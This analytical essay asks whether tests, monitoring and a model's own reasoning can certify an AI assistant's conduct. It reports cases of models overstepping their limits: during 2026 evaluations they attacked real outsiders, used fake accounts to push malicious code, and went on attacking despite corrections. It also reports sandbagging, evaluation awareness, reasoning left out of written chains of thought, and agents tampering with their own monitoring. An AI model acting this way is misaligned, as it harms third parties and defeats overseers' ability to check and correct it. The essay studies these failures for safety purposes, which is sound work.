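None of these percentages measures the size of the effect on behaviour. Anthropic's activation score comes closest, because it counts only transcripts in which suspicion seems to have shaped a choice. But cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't report how much Mythos 5.2's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

A model's suspicions about a test can skew the result in either direction. If it thinks its surroundings are simulated, it may conclude that nobody can get hurt and act more recklessly than it would in use, so the test overstates the danger. If it thinks its conduct is being checked, it may behave better than usual, and the test then understates the danger. On the ward, an assistant that thought the patients were fictional might let an unsigned order through, while one that thought its obedience was being graded might check more carefully for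 the signature.

There is some evidence that current models behave differently when tested. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's December findings, mentions that models sometimes perform differently when someone is monitoring them.

A model might also do worse on purpose, which is called sandbagging. UK AISI had studied more than 30 advanced models by December 2025. According to the law firm CMS's summary of the results, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control* (2026), models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but there was no evidence yet that they tried it spontaneously. Also in December 2025, UK AISI published a trial of ten methods for detecting sandbagging. Sandbagging would do little to help an unfit assistant get a certificate for dose conversion, since an assistant that converts doses badly on purpose fails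 the test. It does threaten absence claims, because a model that hides its ability to help build a weapon looks just like one that lacks it.

### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

Much of the best evidence on how models act when they suspect they are being tested comes from tests that went wrong. Before releasing a model, Anthropic gives it capture-the-flag exercises, in which it has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access and did not specify which systems were off limits. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the exercises.

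In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents that Anthropic found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and broke into the company's systems. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security firm's database. An unreleased research model lost its target, broke into a stranger's system, and stopped when it recognised a real company. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible, repeatedly tried to give up, and got into a third party's machine. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during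 testing* (2026) reports a similar OpenAI case involving the same testing firm.

Anthropic at first judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model through a test. On this reading, the models had fairly good reason to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise, because they had been told there was no internet. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, its newest, had stopped by itself.

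Six weeks later Anthropic revised both judgements. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed. It now faulted the models for recklessness and for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on.

The case for bias in Mythos 5 rests on comparing its reasoning during the incident with the judgements of fresh copies of the model. Anthropic showed each result the model had received separately to a fresh copy. The copies judged 79 per cent of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly labelled evidence as real at only 1 per cent of its steps, described it as part of the simulation at 72 per cent, and did not address the question at the rest. Mythos 5 could therefore tell a real system from a fake one, but rarely did so once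 it had committed to a plan.

Anthropic also edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, clearer signs that the system was real raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. It still went on to act outside its permitted area in about 45 per cent of replays either way. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, and not a replica, stopped it from using the original route, and in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated one. In the research model, by contrast, what the reasoning said about being in a simulation determined what the model did next. Anthropic inserted a sentence into its reasoning near the end of the incident. The model always backed off within ten steps if the sentence said the situation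 was real, and never did if it said the situation was a simulation. With a neutral sentence, it backed off in 14 per cent of replays.

Without any inserted sentence, the research model backed off in only 5.5 per cent of replays. The stop that had encouraged Anthropic in July was probably luck, although the model might also have stopped at a later step. A certifier who had seen only the original run would have overestimated how often the model backs off.

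Another replay bears on conditional obedience. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40 per cent of the time when three of its own steps came after the reminder. An examiner who tests the signature rule in short exchanges could therefore see much better compliance than a ward where the assistant works for hours.

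### What the audits before release missed

Anthropic admits that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. Much as in Liu's argument, the tests did not contain the histories that mattered, and explaining this does not require assuming that the model was malicious.

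Anthropic's alignment tests also failed to settle a choice between two versions of Mythos 5, one trained with extra tasks meant to teach it to respect boundaries and one trained without them. The version trained without them did slightly worse, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had previously seen between runs. Anthropic released that version because staff found it much more usable. Anthropic now considers releasing it a mistake, and thinks that leaving out the tasks probably contributed to the model's unusually poor conduct.

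After the incidents, Anthropic built simulated exercises that recreate them and ran eight of its models through them. UK AISI also investigated an incident of its own. In July it had deliberately given models internet access for cybersecurity tests, which was then its standard practice. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real volunteer's software project and set up fake accounts to press for its approval. Järviniemi and colleagues at UK AISI then wrote 100 simulated scenarios of this kind and ran eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI through them.

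| Model | Anthropic: runs with any severely harmful action | Järviniemi and colleagues: runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 7% |
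| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 0% |

Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 by far the worst, but their rates for Opus 5 differ by a factor of thirty, partly because Anthropic counted several kinds of harm, such as faking an identity, while UK AISI counted only the last stage of an attack. Anthropic's simulated exercises also adapt as they run to try to draw out bad behaviour, so Anthropic warns that its rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give.

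The ranking of models also changes with the situation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to break out of its restricted environment in 70 per cent of runs on ordinary coding tasks that could not be finished otherwise, and Mythos 5 did so in 59 per cent, though Sonnet 4.6 had caused severe harm in only 27 per cent of the capture-the-flag runs. Anthropic also gave Opus 5 the incident transcripts, each cut off just before a harmful decision. Opus 5 always refused to continue the Mythos 5 transcript but almost never refused to continue the research model's. A certificate stating that Opus 5 "stops before attacking outsiders" would have been right or wrong depending on which transcript the examiner chose.

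### Two explanations for the same improvement

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5 in both sets of exercises. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that the two organisations disagree about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of being evaluated.

Anthropic took a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and continued its training with a wider range of tasks on respecting boundaries. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, the resulting model had a median score of 2, compared with 4 for the released Mythos 5 and 6 for the half-trained copy before this extra training. Anthropic also found that when the newer models concluded that their surroundings were fake, they still caused severe harm less often than Mythos 5 did. It doesn't claim to have found the root cause of the bias.

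Järviniemi and colleagues say that they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to alignment. The newer Claude models recognised the exercise as an alignment evaluation far more often than Mythos 5 did. In replays of UK AISI's own incident, the researchers noticed that models whose reasoning raised the possibility of an evaluation generally left the target alone. This is only a correlation, and a more cautious model might both notice more and do less harm. But the same pattern would appear if the newer models had mostly become better at spotting the test.

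Anthropic's training experiment doesn't quite settle the matter, because it also measured biased reasoning in simulated scenarios. Some of the tasks on respecting boundaries were impossible, and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. The incident exercises have much the same form. Such training could improve a model's judgement, teach it to recognise a familiar kind of exercise, or do both. To separate these effects, researchers would have to compare the models in situations that none of them recognises, or weaken the internal signs of recognition and see whether behaviour changes.

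For a certifier, UK AISI's caution is the better starting point. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs, and the rule of three would put its failure rate below 1 per cent. But the runs were 100 scenarios repeated three times, so a careful examiner might put the bound at 3 per cent. With either bound, the model may have identified the test's purpose, and a certificate also has to cover cases where it doesn't. GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent may instead overstate what it would do to real people, because it nearly always wrote that the results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still count that figure as important evidence, because the attacks went beyond the model's instructions even inside a simulation, and because Mythos 5 had also described its target as simulated in the real incident.

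Mythos 5 held to that view despite repeated correction. Järviniemi and colleagues rewrote the summary from which the model resumed its work, adding up to 16 clarifications that the volunteer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four of them, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16, it kept attacking in all 25 replays, and when a section headed "do not attack" was added, it still attacked in 3 of 25. Six of the seven models compared, all except Opus 5.5, often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm a real person. The size of the gap depended partly on how the researchers worded the question, but it is a reason for caution about certifying conduct by questioning a model, which can explain a rule correctly and still break it.

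### Agents in teams

Even if a model doesn't recognise when it is being tested, it might behave differently in use because it is working with other agents. Each run in Anthropic's incidents involved a single model working alone, and Anthropic is now extending its tests to settings with several agents. One of its simulated exercises already comes close to that. It is modelled on an attack that OpenAI's models carried out on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and includes a message board where other agents have left notes about how to proceed. None of the eight production models that Anthropic tried went through with the attack, but a variant of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to be more willing to cheat on tasks carried it out in 38 per cent of runs. The result for the production models is somewhat reassuring, but reading notes may affect a model differently from working with a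 teammate who takes a shortcut and gets away with it.

Testing agents one at a time can miss what they would do together. If each of 20 agents independently cheats 2 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one cheats is about one in three. If the others tended to copy a cheat they saw succeed, one lapse could spread through the team, and trials of a single agent would not reveal this. If the ward assistant exchanges messages with the pharmacy's own agent, certifying the assistant alone leaves their interaction untested. At a minimum, the certificate's scope should list the other agents, and the examiners should include some trials in which one of those agents cheats successfully.

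### Better tests and monitoring after release

For much ordinary work, the solution is better testing. If a model recognises artificial orders, examiners should use real ones, and monitoring after release can catch failures the tests miss. When the hospital runs its assistant silently alongside the pharmacists, the test orders are the ward's own, with the same spelling mistakes and half-finished notes, so little in them indicates to the assistant that it is being tested. Dose conversion can be certified this way without determining whether the model can detect a test.

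Dangerous conduct is much harder to test realistically. Examiners can't let a model attack real strangers, and the most realistic exercises in 2026 were the ones that hurt outsiders. A safe exercise has to be a simulation that the model mistakes for reality, and each generation of models is better at spotting simulations. UK AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main replay results because the model so often recognised the replays as simulations. Anthropic has added impossible tasks with mixed signals to its standard tests, but expects that other gaps remain.

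More realistic tests also wouldn't help if a model mistook real work for a test. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI has reported signs of simulation awareness in 0.76 per cent of traffic from its internal use. At that rate, an assistant handling 500 orders a day would treat about four as simulated.

Monitoring does not depend on fooling the model, and it has a fairly good record here. Anthropic ran its monitors over the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters it applies to cybersecurity requests in its public products would have blocked all three, and a filter for risky actions in its coding tool would have blocked two. Anthropic had switched such filters off for the tests. New monitors that stop a model mid-task also caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built them after the incidents, so this is weak evidence that they would catch new cases. Another monitor,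 which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because it accepted the model's explanation that nothing was real. UK AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than expected.

How quickly an incident is found and stopped also depends on whether anyone is watching. When somebody at UK AISI raised the alarm in July, staff stopped every run within an hour. Anthropic's earliest incident took place in January 2026 but came to light only in August. The company began looking only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and its first search missed the January case. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing themselves. A certificate that relies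 on monitoring to cover what the tests could not should therefore say who reads the records, how soon, and who can switch the system off.

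## Can outputs show that a model obeyed a rule?

Monitoring can catch an unsigned order after the ward assistant has released it, but it can't show why the assistant released all the others. The assistant may have released them because it found a second signature on each, or because they looked like orders that people normally approve. Agustin V. Startari, who writes about language and authority, presents as a theorem his argument that nobody can tell which reason applies in a present-day language model, however long they observe it.

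### Startari's argument

Startari (2025), in *TLOC* (short for "Theorem of the Limit of Conditional Obedience Verification"), imagines a model instructed to respond only to legally valid requests, and gives three sample exchanges. One user asks how to falsify income to get a loan, and the model refuses. Another asks how to report freelance income, which is legal, and gets the same refusal. A third asks how to manipulate accounting entries to avoid tax and receives a guide to "aggressive tax planning".

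The outputs show that the second and third responses are wrong. The first is right, but the output doesn't show why the model gave it. The model may have judged the request unlawful, or it may only have produced the kind of sentence that usually follows a word like "falsify". A model that refused every question about income would also have responded correctly to this request.

Startari states the problem in symbols. The request is x and the model's output is y. C(x) is the condition, which equals 1 if the request is valid and 0 if it isn't. π(x) stands for the activations the model computes on the way from x to y. Conditional obedience then means:

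C(x) = 1 ⇒ π(x) ⊢ Exec(y) ∧ y ⊨ C

When the request is valid, the activations must logically entail producing the output, and the output must comply with the condition. To verify obedience, an observer needs proof that the model evaluated C(x) before producing y.

The theorem covers any model that generates text by statistical approximation and has no logical access to its own activations. Startari concludes that nobody can verify that such a model's output obeyed the condition unless they can explicitly reconstruct how the activations entail it. A proof sketch in an annex depends mainly on an added premise, that nothing in the activations computes C. Startari argues for this premise on the grounds that training adjusts continuous numbers to fit statistical patterns, and that such numbers cannot preserve yes-or-no functions. Larger models would have the same limitation.

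The definition needs some repair before it can be tested. It covers only valid requests, so it requires nothing of the model in the loan example, where C(x) is 0. To match the instruction, it would also have to require the model to withhold its answer when a request is invalid, and to do so because it found the request invalid. The definition also relies on entailment, which holds between statements, but activations are lists of numbers. They entail something only under a scheme that assigns them a meaning.

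### Where the proof fails

A single artificial neuron is a counterexample to the premise about continuous numbers. Suppose the hospital requires two signatures. Let A be 1 if the record holds the first signature and 0 if it doesn't, and define B the same way for the second. The neuron adds A and B, subtracts 1.5, and outputs 1 if the result is above zero.

| First signature (A) | Second signature (B) | A + B − 1.5 | Output |
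|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The neuron has computed "A and B". Its inputs don't have to be exactly 0 or 1, since values of 0.9 and 0.8 still give 1, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0. Networks usually replace the sharp step with a smooth curve, which can give nearly the same outputs. If the neuron multiplies the third column by 20 and applies the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), it outputs about 0.99995 when both signatures are present and at most 0.00005 otherwise. Gradient training can find such weights from examples of the four cases, because a straight line separates the last case from the other three. A second kind of neuron computes "not A" by outputting 1 when 0.5 − A is above zero. Combinations of the two can compute any yes-or-no rule about a finite list of yes-or-no facts.

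This shows only that continuous activations and statistical training don't rule out a language model checking signatures. It doesn't show that any model does so, let alone that any checks legality, which depends on vague terms and disputed cases. Startari's theorem itself exempts programs written in Prolog, a logic-based programming language, even though Prolog runs on chips whose voltages also vary continuously. Engineers count a voltage above one level as 1 and below another as 0, and they know this scheme because they designed it. A trained network comes without such a scheme, which is a serious practical difficulty, but this is a gap in present knowledge and not a logical barrier.

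Startari's premise that models do not compute obedience also undermines the conclusion that obedience is unverifiable. If we knew that no language model ever evaluates the condition, we would know that none of them obeys it, and there would be nothing left to verify. In the freelance example, Startari suggests that a log of activations could confirm that the model never evaluated the condition, but we could confirm this only if we could read the log well enough to recognise an evaluation.

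Without that premise, only the clause about reconstruction is left, and the theorem reduces to the claim that nobody can verify an internal evaluation without being able to find it inside the model. That is true almost by definition, and it leaves open whether researchers can find one. Startari asserts that no architecture allowed this as of 2025, which is an empirical claim that needs experimental evidence. Startari's proposed remedies, including a rule module in front of the model and a validator behind it, don't depend on the theorem either.

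A narrower point still holds. A model can produce a correct refusal in more than one way, and the text of the refusal doesn't show which one it used. Philosophers made this point more carefully long before language models existed.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine that could hold an hour's typed conversation on any subject without any intelligence. A person can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour, so a large, well-funded team could in principle list every string in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by asking what a particular person would answer. The machine stores this list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence in that string. When the person replies, the machine looks for strings that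 begin with all three sentences typed so far, and so on.

Block's machine responds sensibly to whatever the questioner types, yet he thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". All the intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers who wrote them. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, so even knowing how a system would respond to every possible input would not settle the question. This is a stronger result than a certifier normally needs, since no examiner sees every response.

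*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, a good enough test might expose the machine after all. Block considered a similar objection, that a machine with an old list couldn't discuss this week's news, and answered that an intelligent castaway couldn't either.

More practically, a hospital shouldn't worry much about the machine because nobody could build it. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10³⁰⁰ strings of 100 words, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A model with a trillion weights can't store a reply to each string. If it does well on orders that examiners have just made up, it must be using a method that works across different orders. Behavioural testing can therefore rule out a pure lookup table, given what we know about the model's size. It is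 much worse at ruling out a simple general method, such as releasing any order with pharmacy notes attached, because a model needs very little space to store such a rule.

Block's argument also doesn't imply that trained models lack intelligence. Block allows that a machine with general methods of learning and problem solving would have an intelligence of its own, even though people designed it. Block also imagines Martians who behave just as we do but whose minds process information differently, and thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent for that reason. A certifier can likewise accept different ways of following the signature rule. The assistant might check by attending to one field or by comparing several, and the certifier only has to exclude processes that never check for the signature.

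### How many rules fit the same record

Block's machine produces the right outputs by the wrong process. An examiner with a finite set of tests also faces the problem that later outputs may be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes the best-known form of this problem, from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. On that reading, the correct answer is 5, and every sum the person had done before fits both functions.

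If five yes-or-no facts describe an order on the ward, there are 32 kinds of order and 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules for which kinds to release. Examiners can test all 32 kinds and rule out every rule but one, provided the assistant responds only to those five facts. With 40 facts, there are about 1.1 trillion kinds of order. After a million tests, nearly all of them remain untested, and each untested kind doubles the number of rules consistent with the results.

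Most of those rules are absurd, and examiners can reasonably dismiss them by preferring simple ones. That preference excludes something like quus, which nobody would expect a ward assistant to learn. It does not exclude the shortcut the hospital has most reason to fear, "release if there are notes", because that rule is just as simple as "release if there is a second signature".

Kripke's sceptic demands much more than a certifier needs to. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the sceptic lets us know everything about a person's past behaviour and mind, and still asks which fact makes it true that the person meant "plus". An instruction in the person's head doesn't settle the question, because it too could have a deviant interpretation. The person's dispositions don't settle it either. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. We want to call that a mistake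 in addition, but if dispositions determine the rule, 28 is the right answer for some other function.

The same argument applies to machines whose internals we can inspect. *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011) sets out Kripke's point that physical machines can break down, and that we can only recognise a breakdown if we already assume which function the machine computes. If the two-signature neuron outputs 1 for a single signature on an overheated chip, we call it a fault because we took the neuron to compute "and". Someone who took it to compute a function with an exception for heat would call the same output correct. White-box access therefore doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic, and anyone who uses the sceptic's argument against behavioural testing has to accept it against inspection too.

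The hospital doesn't need to solve the deepest part of the puzzle, because it has written the rule down and both it and the certifier understand what a second signature is. It wants to know whether next year's releases will match the rule. That question has a definite answer, even if tests alone can't guarantee it, and facts about what the assistant computes could be evidence for one answer over another.

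### Does the doubt apply to people?

A pharmacist who has never released an unsigned order may also have been looking at the notes. No one has examined the pharmacist's brain to check, and people are often wrong about their own reasons. In experiments on "choice blindness", participants chose which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, and the experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Most did not notice the switch and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

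*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) uses evidence about human opacity to argue that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* rejects this argument, which it reduces to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. The second premise is the weak one, because two equally opaque decision-makers may both need closer checking. Hospitals, for example, already require a second signature because they don't rely on the first doctor alone.

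We also have reasons to trust the pharmacist that don't yet apply to the model. The pharmacist learned the rule in much the same way as the supervisors did, and they know from experience what mistakes tired or hurried people make. In Kripke's own solution to the puzzle, we are similarly entitled to say that Jones means addition if Jones's answers agree with the community's often enough and even the mistakes look like failed attempts at the same procedure. Language models agree with us on a very wide range of questions, but their mistakes can be strange. Mythos 5 wrote that an attack would harm a real person and then carried it out, which is not how supervisors expect someone who understands a rule to fail.

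People also commit themselves to the reasons they give. A pharmacist who tells an inquest "I always check the signature" will face awkward questions if they later release an unsigned order, so they have a motive to make the statement true from then on. In follow-up studies of choice blindness, participants tended to stick with the face they had been tricked into defending. This gives the hospital a reason to expect a person's past conduct to continue, though it doesn't prove that the person followed the rule on a particular day. The hospital needs some other reason to expect the same of a model. The scale of use also matters, because copies of the same model may run in hundreds of wards, whereas one pharmacist's bad habit affects only one.

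### When the process matters

For dose conversion, the hospital need not care about any of this. It would accept the standard of reliabilists, philosophers who count a belief as justified if a generally reliable process produced it, and would not ask how the process works. Some uses require more than reliability because the process is part of what someone is owed.

US credit law, for example, requires a lender that refuses an applicant to give reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", according to the official commentary in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*. A plausible reason isn't enough if it played no part in the decision. If a scoring system marked the applicant down for the age of a car, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see what the car has to do with repaying a loan. When a person makes the decision,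 the reasons must likewise come from what that person actually reviewed.

The duty to give true reasons doesn't always require examining a model's internal reasoning. In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on the case of an Austrian customer refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) reports that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied". Handing over the algorithm doesn't count as an intelligible explanation. The document adds that telling customers how far a change in their data would have changed the result may be one appropriate way to explain the decision. An examiner can often find that out by altering one entry at a time and watching the output.

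Courts sometimes overturn a decision because the reason given for it was not the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court kept a block on the government's plan to add a citizenship question to the census. Totenberg and Wang's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question Blocked For Now From 2020 Census* quotes the majority's view that agencies must offer "genuine justifications for important decisions". Nobody could have found the fault by reading the census question. The ruling was contentious, and Mondaq's *Supreme Court Sends 2020 Census Citizenship Question Back* records the complaint that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an "otherwise adequate rationale".

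Australian courts went further and held that an official letter was not a decision. In December 2014 the tax office sent a Mr Pintarich a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive the interest on his debt if he paid a lump sum by the end of January. It later took a different view, and he went to court. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), the first judge found no sign that the responsible officer had done the deliberation or analysis that a decision requires. The appeal court agreed by a majority in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The same words would have bound the tax office if an officer had weighed the matter first. In a sharp response, the Tax Institute (2018) called the legal point intellectually engaging but practically no help in running a modern tax system. That criticism is easy to sympathise with, since Mr Pintarich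 could not tell from the letter whether an officer had considered the matter.

A chain of command depends on process for a different reason. An order has authority because the person who gave it was entitled to, and a subordinate is supposed to act on it for that reason. Startari lists command execution among the fields where outcomes alone are insufficient, but doesn't develop the example. A supply system that moves ammunition on orders from authorised officers could verify the sender's credentials, or it could respond to anything written in the right format and tone. Both versions do the same thing as long as every order is genuine. An enemy who forges an order will imitate the format and tone, because those are the parts that can be copied. A low failure rate on past orders is therefore poor evidence that the system checks credentials, since the forger chooses the input on which the two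 versions differ. It is also poor evidence that the system will refuse unlawful orders from a genuine superior, whose credentials are in order.

Even where nobody is entitled to a particular process and nobody is cheating, the process matters for orders unlike any in the tests. Suppose the ward assistant relies on the notes instead of checking for a second signature, and 2 per cent of the 500 daily orders arrive without one. If the hospital adopts a template that fills in the notes automatically, the assistant will start releasing about ten unsigned orders a day.

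Examiners could expose this shortcut from outputs alone by testing orders that have notes but no second signature. But an assistant that holds such orders back may only be reacting to a shorter record. To check, the examiners can add the name of someone who has no authority to sign, matched in length to the real signer's name. They can then move the real signature to the wrong field, or attach one from a different order. Each test the assistant passes rules out another explanation, which strengthens the case that it checks for a valid signature. An assistant that passes them all could still be relying on some other feature of the orders that nobody thought to vary, or it could check the right field every time but occasionally misread it.

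## Can a model's own account serve as evidence?

Examiners who run out of features to vary could ask the ward assistant why it released an order. The assistant would generate its explanation token by token, as it does all its text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation matches the computation that led to the release. The explanation might still match often enough to be useful. Researchers have studied this question for the reasoning a model writes before it answers, the confidence it states in an answer, and what it admits when asked afterwards whether it broke a rule.

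### Planting a reason and looking for it

To find out whether a model's written reasoning leaves something out, a researcher has to know what the model relied on. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this by giving a model a multiple-choice question, then the same question with a hint that pointed to one of the answers. If the model switched to that answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and a complete account would mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) lists their six types of hint: sycophancy, consistency, visual pattern, metadata, grader hacking and unethical information. A sycophancy hint, for instance, tells the model that somebody favours a particular answer.

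Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had made a difference, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it, so the length of an explanation is not evidence that it is complete.

Both models date from early 2025. Young has since repeated the experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights, asking each one 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each type of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, or about 29 per cent of the runs that contained one. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. A certifier therefore can't assume that one model's disclosure rate applies to another. The rates also depend on how the reasoning is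 classified. When Young applied three methods to the same runs, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

An examiner who reads only the models' final answers will miss most of what they disclose. By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6 per cent of their answers.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes what such experiments measure, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

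A model might try the hinted option first and then find a sound argument for it. The argument then did lead to the answer, even if the model's account leaves out the hint. Such an omission is harmless for dose conversions, but for the signature rule the examiner most wants to know the unmentioned cause.

Whether a model mentions a hint can also depend on the kind of hint. Young cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent. A shortcut like "release if there are notes" usually gives the right result, so it may resemble a helpful hint more than a harmful one.

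### How training can teach a model to leave things out

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce whatever earned a high score. If the score falls whenever the model mentions a shortcut in its reasoning, training can lead the model to take fewer shortcuts or only to mention fewer. An examiner who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would record an improvement in both cases.

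Avoiding such penalties may not be enough. Chen and colleagues also studied models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward. According to Young, these models mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time. An examiner who wants to rely on written reasoning therefore needs to know how the developers trained the model, and in particular whether they rewarded or penalised the reasoning, even by mistake.

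### Reasoning without written working

A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can carry out before it produces a token. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down some intermediate results and continue from them, so the written text is part of the computation. This is the best reason to treat written reasoning as a record of that computation.

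Models need to write down their reasoning for fewer problems than they used to. UK AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve with no written working. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a student who is strong at mathematics competitions about 40 minutes, while no earlier model had got past about 6 minutes. Earlier models would have had to write something down to solve a 20-minute problem, but Astra may solve it and leave nothing for an examiner to read. An examiner can therefore no longer infer from short or missing written reasoning that the model did little reasoning.

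The trend will probably continue, because it comes from the same changes that make models better. OpenAI researchers including Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without written working when their initial training has made them better at predicting text. Some architectural changes also improve this ability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the effect of better text prediction. It also cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes the vectors through the same layers several times. That would give it more steps before each token. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report this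 kind of change.

Models are also gaining some control over what they write. In March 2026 OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented their lack of control as reassuring. By December UK AISI had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, though they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave out content in ordinary use.

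### What written reasoning is still good for

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Mikulik et al., 2025) recommends reading models' reasoning alongside other safety methods, because the intention to misbehave sometimes appears there in plain language. It accepts that some misbehaviour will still go unnoticed, and warns that the opportunity to monitor models this way may be fragile.

Their case doesn't require the reasoning to be complete. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. An incomplete record can still help considerably with this. Suppose the ward assistant habitually releases unsigned orders because of what the notes say, and its reasoning mentions this in only 25 per cent of cases. If the omissions are independent, the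 chance that the reasoning mentions it at least once in ten such releases is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 per cent. At a disclosure rate of 2 per cent, the chance is about 18 per cent. Written reasoning can thus reveal a repeated fault even when it is unreliable about any single release, unless the model omits that kind of reason nearly every time.

Recent experience gives some support to using a model's own account as evidence. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of internal work, but their reasoning remained transparent as they did so. UK AISI also considers monitoring useful, particularly where misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

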